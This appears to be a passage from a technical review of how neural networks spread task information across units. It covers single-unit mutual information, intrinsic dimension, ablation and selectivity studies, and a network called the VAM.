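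The participation ratio also does not measure the amount of irrelevant variation. In the earlier example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 gave a ratio of 2. If the largest variance shrinks to 1, the ratio rises to 3 even though the total variance halves. If the differences between the average responses to each target stayed the same, individual units would on average become more informative about direction as dimensionality increased.

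The relevant quantity is the share of the variance that lies within groups of images with the same target:

within-target share = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

The ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T) is the share of the total variance, summed over all units, that lies within the groups. Rotating the activity does not change this share. If it stayed level between layers 4 and 6 while single-unit information fell, the network would probably have redistributed the target signal among its units. If the share rose, irrelevant variation would have grown relative to the target signal.

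In trained classifiers, variability within classes usually shrinks with depth relative to the differences between classes. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a geometric law for this decrease, in which the total compression depends mainly on the number of layers divided by their width. The law applies to networks with equally wide layers and no ReLUs, so it gives no precise prediction for the VAM. But steady compression would tend to make units more informative with depth, so it is a better candidate for explaining the final rise than the fall.

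### Layer width and shrinking maps

Width cannot explain the peak in layer 4 or the first drop, because layers 3, 4 and 5 all have 128 channels. The increase to 256 channels could contribute to the further drop in layer 6, but single-unit information rises in the fully connected layer, which has 1,024 units.

Other evidence also suggests that width has no simple effect. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks with one hidden layer and counted local codes, units whose activity completely separates one class from all the others. The number of local codes peaked at about 1,000 hidden units, while the proportion of hidden units that were local codes peaked at about 500. Widening a layer could therefore make local codes more or less common, depending on its starting width.

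Although the number of channels stays constant, each map shrinks from 16 by 16 positions in layer 4 to 8 by 8 in layer 5, which reduces the layer's total number of values from 32,768 to 8,192. In a large map, the location of activity can indicate the flock's position. As the maps shrink, the network may have to encode more of the information about position in how strongly each channel responds. The channel maxima would then vary more among images with the same target, so single-unit information about direction would fall.

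This possibility fits the finding that a decoder using the maxima became better at reading position up to layer 6. Both kinds of model have the same maps, so it could explain only a part of the fall that they share. It remains untested, but training a network that shrinks its maps more slowly would test it.

### The readout and the final rise

Jaffe and colleagues tentatively attributed the final rise to the need to select one direction. But this need does not explain why individual units become more informative, because the four outputs are weighted sums, which could also extract the direction from many weakly informative units.

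A theorem by Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, provides a possible reason. It concerns a classifier with one hidden layer, trained from very small starting weights:

1. Early in training, each hidden unit's input weights turn towards the average input of one class, and its output weights turn towards the answer for that class. Some units may instead become permanently silent.
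2. Each remaining unit is then active for its own class and silent for all the others.
3. From this point, each class trains its own group of units. For images of the same class, the pattern of activity across these units becomes the same, although its overall strength can vary.

With four equally common directions, every active unit would become a perfect detector, with normalised information of about 0.41. The theorem requires inputs to be positively correlated within a class and negatively correlated between classes. With more than two classes, each unit must also favour one class from the start. It is unknown whether the activity entering the VAM's fully connected layer meets these conditions.

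Findings from other networks conflict on whether units near the output are more selective. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity stayed high in the last module of ResNet-50. But Gale and colleagues found far fewer local codes when each class had its own output unit, as each answer does in the VAM, than when the output was a pattern across 50 units. They therefore expected few local codes in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier. The findings may differ partly because of the measures used, since one overlapping image disqualifies a local code but hardly changes a unit's mutual information.

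### Dropout in the fully connected layer

The fully connected layer is also the only one with dropout, a training method that silences randomly chosen units. In the VAM, each unit has a 0.5 probability of being silenced each time the network processes a training image. If only one unit detected left-pointing targets, its signal would be missing half the time, but if four units did, all four would be silenced only one time in sixteen. Dropout therefore favours repeating information across units, which raises the average single-unit information.

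Three studies support parts of this explanation:

- Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on simple logical tasks. Dropout rates of up to 0.5 increased the redundancy between units. They measured redundancy in relation to the state of the next layer, not to a task variable.
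- Kornblith and colleagues found that dropout in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 raised class separation from 0.349 to 0.461. Their measure does not change when activity is rotated, so it cannot show whether individual units became more informative.
- Gale and colleagues found an average of 18.4 local codes without dropout, 16.1 at a rate of 20 per cent, 20.7 at 50 per cent and 73.8 at 90 per cent. The effect was large only at rates well above the VAM's.

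A distributed code can survive dropout. In the earlier example of 256 independent units with a d′ of 0.3, silencing half of them would lower the combined d′ from 4.8 to 3.4, and a decoder adjusted to the remaining units would still be right about 96 per cent of the time. Dropout penalises reliance on a few irreplaceable units, which a network can avoid either by copying detectors or by spreading the signal across many units. Only copying would be expected to produce a high single-unit average like the one in the fully connected layer.

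The rise at the fully connected layer could have three explanations: the layer is closer to the output, it uses dropout, and its units are no longer defined as the maximum of a map. Retraining the models without dropout would show how much of the rise depends on it. Adding a second fully connected layer, also without dropout, would help to separate the other two explanations. The rise should already appear in the first fully connected layer if it comes mainly from the new definition of a unit, but most of it should move to the second if it comes from closeness to the output.

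## Image classifiers: information that is discarded and information that is spread

When single-unit information about a variable falls with depth, the network may be removing the variable or keeping it in a form that can't be decoded from one unit. The VAM keeps target direction, since a linear decoder can still recover it from the late layers. Muratore and colleagues interpreted similar falls for contrast, edges and corners in image classifiers as removal. Curves of the same shape have therefore been used to support opposite conclusions about what a layer contains.

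### The hunchback of intrinsic dimension

In this literature, the word "hunchback" first described dimension rather than information. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) studied 14 classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, all trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each network, they took 500 images from each of seven categories, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each category's activity at each layer, and averaged the seven estimates.

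Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂. If the points are evenly spread over such short distances on a surface of dimension d, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows the distribution

f(μ) = d μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

The logarithm of μ then averages 1/d, so the maximum-likelihood estimate from N images is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

An average logarithm of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. If the second neighbour is typically about 1 per cent farther away than the first, the estimate is 100.

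In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated dimension peaked at 100 to 120, between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the network, and then fell steadily. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds. In the last hidden layer, measured with about 2,000 images from all categories, the dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer errors on new images (the correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94). In an untrained VGG-16, the dimension barely changed across layers.

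Ansuini and colleagues proposed that the initial rise occurs because photographs differ greatly in properties irrelevant to their category, such as overall brightness. These differences stretch the cloud of points along a few directions, and the early layers remove the stretch. They tested the idea on a small network for handwritten digits that had shown no initial rise. They brightened each image by a random amount, the same for every pixel, which lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98 per cent accuracy, and its profile now had a hunchback.

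Random brightness gives the images one more way to vary, so the true dimension should have risen slightly. The estimate fell because brightness dominated the distances between images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can reduce the measured dimension to 1, and a network that shrinks the coordinate again will appear to add dimensions. That study's convolutional networks learned from artificial data without such a stretch, and their estimated dimension fell from the first layer to the last.

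This fits Schulte and Rügamer's proof that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise with depth. They argue that the estimates instead reflect the spread of variance, because the curves closely follow the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But not every linear measure behaves this way. When Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance, trained and untrained versions of VGG-16 had similar profiles, whereas their TwoNN profiles clearly differed.

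Whatever the estimates measure, their rise and fall across the layers is easy to reproduce. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared three estimators on AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and all three showed this pattern. The newest one placed the VGG-16 peak at the second max-pooling stage, less than a quarter of the way through the network. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) found the same pattern in DINOv2 and CLIP, two image models that learn without category labels.

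However, a dimension estimate is not specific to any variable, so the rise cannot show that the early layers removed information about brightness or any other property. Showing that requires measuring the information about each property directly.

### Brightness, contrast, edges and corners in VGG-16

Muratore and colleagues, whose group included two of the researchers behind the 2019 study, made these measurements in VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Each convolutional unit in their study responded to a limited patch of the image, and the researchers calculated four properties of that patch:

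- Luminosity is the average pixel intensity.
- Contrast is the average output of a Sobel filter, which responds to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels.
- Orientation is the angle of the strongest edge, which they found from the patch's Fourier spectrum.
- The corner measure is the pair of angles of the two strongest edges.

Many patches contain no clear edge, so for orientation Muratore and colleagues kept only the 200 units whose patches had the clearest edges on average, out of the 250 sampled in each layer. For each of these units, they kept the best 500 of the 1,500 images. For corners, they kept 200 units and 400 images. They left the first two layers out of the orientation analysis because the patches there are too small to have a meaningful orientation.

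| Property | Where single-unit information peaks | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | first layer | falls throughout |
| Contrast | third convolutional layer | falls sharply, to below the untrained network |
| Orientation | fifth convolutional layer | falls sharply, to below the untrained network |
| Corners | fifth convolutional layer | falls more gradually, with a plateau in the middle layers |

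Training caused a large loss of luminosity information in the first layer, probably because the positive and negative weights in trained filters nearly cancel. A filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1, for example, gives the same output if every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount. The weights of a small random filter often have mostly the same sign, so its output changes with brightness. The distribution of first-layer weights in the two networks supported this explanation.

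Information about each of three properties, contrast, orientation and corners, has a hunchback profile. Muratore and colleagues suggested that a network needs contrast to find edges and edges to find corners, and that each property becomes useless or even harmful once later layers have built on it. The untrained network had no comparable peaks for orientation or corners. The same trends appeared in other VGG networks.

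The results support the 2019 explanation of the dimension hunchback best for luminosity, because only luminosity information falls throughout the rise in estimated dimension. In VGG-16, the estimated dimension peaks at the second pooling stage, directly after the fourth convolutional layer. Contrast information rises until the third layer and orientation information until the fifth, so most of their decline happens while the estimated dimension is also falling. The comparison is approximate because information and dimension were measured on different images.

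The profiles are harder to interpret because each property is defined over the patch of the image that a unit responds to, and this patch grows with depth. In an image 224 pixels wide, the patch is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 10 in the third, 24 in the fifth and 196 in the thirteenth. "Orientation" therefore means the angle of a small edge in an early layer, but the dominant angle of almost the whole scene in a late one. A late unit might signal the angle of one object's outline accurately and still score poorly for the scene. Part of the fall could therefore come from the change in what is measured, even if no information is discarded or spread across units. The VAM's profile for target direction does not have this problem, because target direction is the same variable in every layer.

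### Image category

VGG-16 is trained to classify images by category. In the trained network, single-unit information about category stayed low and stable for about half the depth, rose smoothly in the last convolutional layers and then increased abruptly in the fully connected layers, with no hunchback in the profile.

Muratore and colleagues also tested how well linear support vector machines could decode an image's category from groups of units. They used ten ImageNet categories, with 250 images of each for training and 50 for validation. For each layer, they trained the decoder on 100 units drawn at random from the 250 recorded, and repeated this 200 times. Decoding accuracy rose along with single-unit information in the second half of the convolutional layers and was nearly perfect in the fully connected layers. In the first half of the network, decoders did about equally well with trained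 and untrained units, and better than chance with both.

The low accuracy in early layers may be partly due to the choice of units. A hundred first-layer units, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, cover at most 900 of the image's more than 50,000 pixels. A decoder with access to the whole layer might do better. The VAM's decoder used the largest value in every channel's map, so the two decoding curves are not directly comparable.

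Still, the networks differ clearly in how informative single units are about the variable that each network must report. In the last convolutional layers, single units become more informative about category in VGG-16 but less informative about the target in the VAM. The hunchbacks in VGG-16 are for properties that it does not have to report, so they are not precedents for the VAM's hunchback in target information. In this respect they are closer to the VAM's profiles for flankers, layout and position.

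### Trained layers followed by random ones

The architecture alone could cause feature information to fall, because deeper units combine more inputs from larger patches, which might blur a property such as edge angle. To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, Muratore and colleagues built hybrid networks that kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and used random weights in all later layers.

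A hybrid is identical to the trained network up to the chosen layer. If single-unit information then falls as far through the random layers as it does through the trained ones, the architecture is enough to explain the decline. If it stays higher, the trained weights in the later layers must cause the difference.

The answer depended on the property:

- For luminosity, with trained weights up to layer 1, 2 or 3, information stayed consistently higher in the hybrids than in the fully trained network.
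- For contrast, with trained weights up to layer 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, information grew through the random convolutional layers and dropped only in the second fully connected layer.
- For orientation, information dropped steeply from layer 6 onwards even when those layers were random, but it did not reach the low values of the fully trained network. Corners gave a similar but noisier result.

Training itself lowers the information that single units carry about luminosity and contrast. The architecture produces much of the decline in information about orientation, and training adds to it, mainly in the last layers. Muratore and colleagues called the effect of training "active pruning".

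The experiment shows that information is pruned from single units, which is a weaker claim than that it is pruned from the layer. In the case of image contrast, the experiment provides evidence that the layer kept some of the information. In the hybrid with trained weights up to layer 9, the units in layer 9 are the same as in the fully trained network and carry the same reduced information about contrast. If the average unit in layer 10, which has random weights, carries more, that information must come from layer 9, because layer 10 has no other input. The joint activity of layer 9 therefore still contained information about the patch's contrast, although the average unit there carried less of it. The patches in layer 10 are somewhat larger, but this does not affect the argument, since everything a unit in layer 10 receives about its patch passes through layer 9.

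Random weights can easily recover contrast, because raising an image's contrast tends to increase the activity of many units together, which changes the size of almost any weighted sum of those units. At least part of the fall for contrast in the trained network therefore reflects a change in how the layer holds the information rather than its removal.

### A test that separates removal from spreading

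Decoding the same variable from the whole population at the same layers directly tests whether the information is discarded or spread across units. If decoding accuracy stays high while single-unit information falls, the layer has kept the variable. If both fall, the layer has either lost the variable or encodes it in a form that a weighted sum of unit activations cannot recover. In their main text, Muratore and colleagues report population decoding for category but not for the four simpler properties, so the comparison is missing for the properties whose single-unit information falls.

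| Network and variable | Single-unit information in late convolutional layers | Population decoding | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAM, target direction | falls | stays high | the layer keeps the variable |
| VAM, layout | falls | falls | the layer probably discards it |
| VGG-16, category | rises | rises | the variable becomes easier to read |
| VGG-16, contrast | falls | not reported | the hybrids suggest that some remains |
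| VGG-16, luminosity, orientation and corners | falls | not reported | undecided |

To apply the test to VGG-16, a researcher would have to define the variable the same way for every layer, for example as the orientation of the strongest edge in one central square of the image. The decoder would then need either all the units that respond to that square or an equal number of them from each layer.

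*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) decoded the colour, shape and texture of objects from untrained networks. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a decoder identified colour perfectly in one set of images, and shape and texture with more than 60 per cent accuracy in another, where chance was 4.3 per cent. Accuracy for every feature then declined through the fully connected layers. High decoding accuracy in a trained network, or a decline across its layers, therefore cannot be attributed to training without the same measurement in an untrained network.

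Even when decoding accuracy stays high, the layer may have lost only duplicate detectors. Adding units to the decoder one at a time, starting with the most informative, would test this. The code is still specialised if a handful of units nearly match the accuracy of the whole layer, whereas the variable is spread out if accuracy climbs slowly as hundreds of units are added. Researchers could run this analysis on the public VAM models without retraining them.

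### When later units reveal what earlier ones kept

A rise in a later layer can also show that an earlier layer kept a variable, as in the hybrid networks. In *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, Shine, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a fall that occurs during training instead of with depth. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each to recognise handwritten digits. At first, the average unit in both layers became more informative about the digit. Later, the first-layer average fell while the second-layer average kept rising.

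The first layer as a whole must have held at least as much information about the digit as any second-layer unit, by the data-processing inequality. The fall in the first layer's average information per unit therefore cannot mean that the layer had discarded the digit.

Shine and colleagues interpreted the fall as a sign that first-layer units were becoming more specialised, whereas Jaffe and colleagues interpreted a similar fall as a sign that units were becoming less specialised. These interpretations are compatible if the units specialise for different things. A unit specialised for a particular pen stroke may carry little information about the digit, because several digits contain that stroke. Single-unit information about one variable therefore cannot show whether a unit has lost its specialisation or become specialised for something else. In the VAM, the parallel declines for flankers,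 layout and position leave fewer single properties for the late units to specialise in.

### Label information in individual channels

Newer measurements make it possible to check whether a late fall in information about the task variable is common in image classifiers. In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026) measured label information in VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 using Imagenette2, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They averaged each channel's map, sorted the averages into 20 equal-width bins and calculated the channel's mutual information with the label on validation images. They repeated randomised experiments with five seeds.

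Label information rose with depth in the trained networks and stayed low at every depth in the random ones. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the median channel became more informative in the later layers, and a small group of channels became far more informative than the rest. These networks therefore show no sign of the drop in later layers that Jaffe and colleagues found for target direction.

Issitt and colleagues also measured how unequally the information is distributed within a layer, which an average cannot show. If channel c carries m_c, its share is p_c = m_c / Σ m. With the C shares sorted from smallest to largest, the Gini coefficient is

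G = (1/C) Σ (2i − C − 1) p₍ᵢ₎

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all channels carry the same amount of information and close to 1 if one channel carries all of it. In the earlier example of 256 units, the layer with 16 moderately good detectors and the layer with 256 weak units had almost the same mean, but their Gini coefficients would be 0.94 and 0. In the trained classifiers, the coefficient and the share of information held by the top 10 per cent of channels both rose, especially in deeper layers. Both stayed comparatively flat in the random networks.

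In VGG-16, the 6 to 8 channels most informative about a category typically held 5 per cent of the total information about that category, and the top 14 to 16 held 10 per cent. If the information were spread evenly across a layer of 512 channels, the width of VGG-16's last convolutional layers, it would take about 26 channels to reach 5 per cent and 51 to reach 10 per cent.

Issitt and colleagues then set the selected channels to zero. Removing a selected group of 5 per cent of the channels lowered accuracy for its category by roughly 1.5 to 2 per cent, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for the same number of random or uninformative channels. When the group contained 30 per cent of the channels, accuracy for the most affected categories fell by 7 to 19 per cent, compared with about 0.5 to 1 per cent for random channels.

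They concluded that a small set of specialist channels carries nearly all the dependence between features and labels. The measurements support the growing inequality between channels, but not the claim of "nearly all". Shares of summed single-channel information omit any information that is available only from channels in combination, and a layer's many weak channels could together identify the label. Even the chosen channels hold modest shares of the total. Decoding the label from the weak channels alone would show how much label information they contain.

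The difference from the VAM also has several possible causes. For example, Issitt and colleagues averaged each map instead of taking its maximum, and they trained their networks on correct labels instead of human responses. Applying their inequality measures to the VAM would be especially useful, because it would show whether the fall after layer 4 affects most channels or only the best ones.

### Spiking networks

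All these measurements require the researcher to choose bins. Spiking networks avoid this because their units send brief, all-or-nothing signals, as biological neurons do, so a unit's activity is a count. Papadopouli (2026), in *Rare Events, Real Signals*, studied a spiking version of ResNet-18 that classified images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with 72.18 per cent accuracy.

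The network processed each of the 10,000 test images in four time steps, so a neuron could produce zero to four spikes per image. The analysis covered roughly 8,000 neurons per layer and excluded the almost silent ones, which made up about 9.5 per cent. It calculated the mutual information between each remaining neuron's spike count and the image's category.

Neurons in deeper layers were more informative about category. The comparison covers only layers 2, 9 and 16, so it shows an overall rise but could miss a peak and a dip between those depths. The absolute values are necessarily small, since a perfect detector of one category in 100 carries only 0.08 bits. With 10,000 images and no correction for sampling bias, a neuron unrelated to category would appear to carry up to 0.03 bits if it used all five spike counts, and about 0.007 bits if it fired either once or not at all. This bias matters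 for individual neurons, but it would produce a rise with depth only if deeper neurons used more of the possible counts.

To examine how these neurons obtain their information, Papadopouli identified, for each one, the neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with its own more often than chance would predict. The neuron usually stayed silent until at least 5 to 16 per cent of this group fired together, and its firing probability then rose steeply. During this rare joint firing, neurons in the deepest layer signalled their preferred category most reliably. A classifier given the identities of the group members that had fired predicted the neuron's response only slightly better than one given only their number.

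Even the most informative single neurons in this network therefore depend on the combined firing of many neurons in the layer below, much as in the earlier example of pooling weak units.

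## Whether networks depend on their selective units

A unit's activity can carry complete information about the target direction and still have no effect on the network's answer, for instance if all the unit's outgoing weights are zero. Mutual information and decoding accuracy measure what an observer could read from a layer. To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to change the activity and measure the effect on the output, or at least find a property of the activity that predicts the network's behaviour.

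Even for a unit that the network does use, information is a poor guide to importance. Gutknecht and colleagues treat removal, or ablation, as replacing the unit's activity with a signal unrelated to the variable and to the other units. Only the information in the other units then remains. If a layer has two units, removing the first therefore costs

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y) = U₁ + S

The first unit's own information is R + U₁, which has only the unique information U₁ in common with the information lost when the unit is removed. For example, a perfect left/right detector carries 1 bit, but if another unit is an exact copy, removing the detector loses no information. Removing one unit of an XOR pair loses the full 1 bit, although that unit carries 0 bits by itself.

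### Ablation and training against selectivity

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) fixed the activity of single units at zero and measured how much the error on test images rose. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each unit, they also calculated a selectivity index, which compares its mean activity for the class that activates it most with its mean activity for all the others.

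Removing the more selective units did little or no extra harm, which suggests that the networks did not depend mainly on them. In the MNIST network, selectivity and harm were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Ranking units by mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

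In the same experiments, batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of training images, made the CIFAR-10 channels less selective for single classes but raised their mutual information with the class.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed selective units in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

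loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity index

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Discouraging it did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | none detectable |
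| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | down about 2 per cent |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | down about 1 per cent |

Encouraging selectivity lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 even at the smallest α tested, and a large α reduced it to about 25 per cent.

A network could reduce the penalty by moving its class signals from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums of unit activity that were most selective for a class. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, so such a move alone did not explain the result. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this selectivity hardly changed. If single units there did become less selective, the penalty had moved the class signal into combinations of units, much as Jaffe and colleagues propose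 for the VAM's last two convolutional layers. The experiment shows that a network can work well with such a code, but not that it would develop one without the penalty.

Training can also concentrate a code in fewer units without obviously harming performance. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) penalised units in a language model for being active together. A concept that had involved 562 units came to involve only one, and the model's quality did not suffer, although Oskin did not measure the effect on unfamiliar combinations of concepts. Networks can therefore perform well with very different codes. The stage of training also matters. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs, which ablating units in a finished network would not reveal.

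### Ablation in order of information

Morcos and colleagues compared units from all layers together. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) showed that this comparison can hide or even reverse the link between a neuron's information and its importance.

The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The networks for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. Each set-up was repeated with 35 or 50 different sets of starting weights, and the activation function and training method also varied.

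For networks with ReLUs, they recorded only whether each neuron was active or silent. Finer bins hardly changed the ranking of neurons. They then calculated the entropy of each neuron's activity, its mutual information with the class, and its Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity. KL selectivity measures how far the neuron's activity for its most distinctive class departs from its overall activity. It is the largest value of Σ p(t|y) log₂ [p(t|y)/p(t)] over all classes y, where t is the neuron's activity.

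A perfect detector of one digit among ten has a mutual information of 0.47 bits and a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits. A neuron that is active for exactly five digits scores 1 bit on both, so the two measures rank the two neurons in opposite order.

In the MNIST networks, all three quantities were higher in the second hidden layer than in the first, whatever the activation function or training method. Entropy and mutual information also rose in the Fashion-MNIST networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the increase from the second to the fourth hidden layer was small. Amjad and colleagues concluded that individual neurons provide class information in the deeper layers, but that several neurons are needed together to provide it in the early layers. This shift, like the results of Ehrlich and colleagues, is the opposite of the change inferred for the VAM's late convolutional layers. Amjad and colleagues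 also suggested that the deeper neurons were more redundant, since a whole layer cannot have more information about the class than the layer before it.

The researchers then set neurons to zero in order of their scores, starting from either the highest or the lowest, and measured the error on test images as they removed more neurons. They removed many because losing a single redundant neuron usually has little effect.

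When all the hidden neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small in networks trained with weight decay and large in those trained with dropout. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, however, removing the least informative neurons usually did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative usually did more.

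An invented example shows how both results can hold:

| Neuron | Information about the class | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|
| A, first layer | 0.05 bits | 6 points |
| B, first layer | 0.10 bits | 10 points |
| C, second layer | 0.40 bits | 1 point |
| D, second layer | 0.50 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but when the two layers are pooled, the less informative neurons matter more, because the second layer builds on the general features that the first layer detects. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues concluded that information values from different layers should not be compared as measures of importance. The drop in single-unit information after layer 4 of the VAM therefore does not mean that the average unit in layer 5 matters less to the output.

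The order in which neurons were removed made little difference in two of the layers, and Amjad and colleagues believed the reasons were opposite. In the second layer of the MNIST network, neurons were individually informative but largely redundant. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, each neuron's activity varied a great deal but carried little information about the class unless combined with that of other neurons. So when the order of removal barely changes an ablation curve, the layer could be either redundant or using a distributed code.

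In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 neurons were active. Removing them stopped the network from classifying at all, while removing all the others changed almost nothing. In the fourth layer, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but destroying it required removing about 250.

The link within layers was weak in networks with sigmoid activation functions, which limit activity to between 0 and 1, and in networks trained with batch normalisation. The VAM uses a related normalisation, so the link might be weak there too. Amjad and colleagues did not test convolutional networks.

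### Groups of units and directions

More recent experiments confirm that removing one unit can be misleading. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language-model unit that distinguished function words from content words. Disabling its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing a feature's direction from the activity of all units at once. This test would show whether the network uses the feature, but not how many units carry it.

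*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) tries many combinations of units instead. It considers all the on/off patterns, or masks, that leave the network able to perform a task, and calculates the importance of unit i as

1 − H(mᵢ | task, correct)

where mᵢ is 1 if the unit stays on and 0 if it is off. If every successful mask keeps the unit on, its importance is 1. With two interchangeable copies, three of the four masks succeed and each copy is on in two of them, so each has an importance of 0.08. Removing either copy alone would have suggested that it had none.

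Removing a whole group of selective units often has a clear effect. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the vision part of a model made it worse at recognising faces. Stimulating 15 per cent of these units made the model detect a face in nearly every image. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model affected classification more than switching off random neurons.

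The results of Amjad and colleagues imply that random neurons are a fair comparison only if they come from the same layers as the neurons being tested. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used such a control in Pythia-160M, a small language model. It set 2,672 of the model's 36,864 neurons to zero, chosen because they had counterparts in another model. This made the model's predictions far worse than zeroing the same number of other neurons with the same distribution over layers did.

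Near the output, a network can depend on just one or a few neurons. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a network that fills in number puzzles, using boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Removing the final-layer neurons associated with one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 but barely affected the other cell. The middle layers already ranked the correct digit first, and the final-layer neurons then raised its probability. Jaffe and colleagues proposed a similar role for the VAM's fully connected layer, where single-unit information rises again.

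A different approach is to measure how much each channel contributes to the output. In its simplest form, a channel's contribution is its activity multiplied by the effect of a small change in that activity:

contribution = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

A highly active channel can thus make no contribution, or a negative one. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied a refined version to ResNet-50. Contributions were concentrated in a smaller share of channels than activity was, and became more concentrated with depth. Removing 2 per cent of the channels in one layer, chosen by their contributions, greatly reduced accuracy for black widow spiders but left other classes largely unaffected.

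The dimensionality of activity and contributions also rose with depth in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues measured dimensionality from class averages, whereas Jaffe and colleagues measured variation among images with the same target, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, higher dimensionality can evidently occur alongside dependence on a smaller share of channels, so higher dimensionality is weaker evidence for a distributed code in the VAM.

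### How many units each variable needs

Another test is to measure how well a random sample of units performs without the rest. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied this test to a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. The top layer describes the face in each image with 512 units, and comparing the descriptions of two images shows whether the faces belong to the same person.

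Parde and colleagues tested random samples of 2 to 512 of these units, with 50 samples of each size, on about 22,000 images of 3,531 people. They measured identification by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that two images of the same person receive a higher similarity score than two images of different people. Chance is 0.5. They also trained new classifiers to predict gender and viewpoint from the same units.

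| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the average unit | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Units with a significant effect | all | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Performance with 512 units | AUC about 1.0 | 91.1% correct | error of 7.35 degrees |
| Performance with fewer units | AUC 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4, 0.72 with 2 | declines steadily | no better than chance with 32 |

Identity accounted for 69.1 per cent of the variance in the units' responses, far more than the 16 per cent or so expected by chance with so few images per person. The units were also only weakly correlated, with 95 per cent of pairwise correlations below 0.17 in size, so each unit provided strong and largely separate evidence about identity.

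Gender is a clear example of a distributed code. If gender explains 0.45 per cent of a unit's variance, the unit has a d′ of about 0.14 and alone would classify gender correctly only 53 per cent of the time. If all 512 units were independent, their combined d′ would be about 3.1 and a decoder would be correct about 94 per cent of the time, close to the 91.1 per cent that Parde and colleagues found.

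The same layer can encode one variable in a few units and another across many, because each unit's activity is a sum of several influences. Identity causes most of the variation in every unit, so a decoder can read it from a few units. Gender and viewpoint shift the same units only slightly, so a decoder has to average over many units to remove the noise from the much larger differences between individuals.

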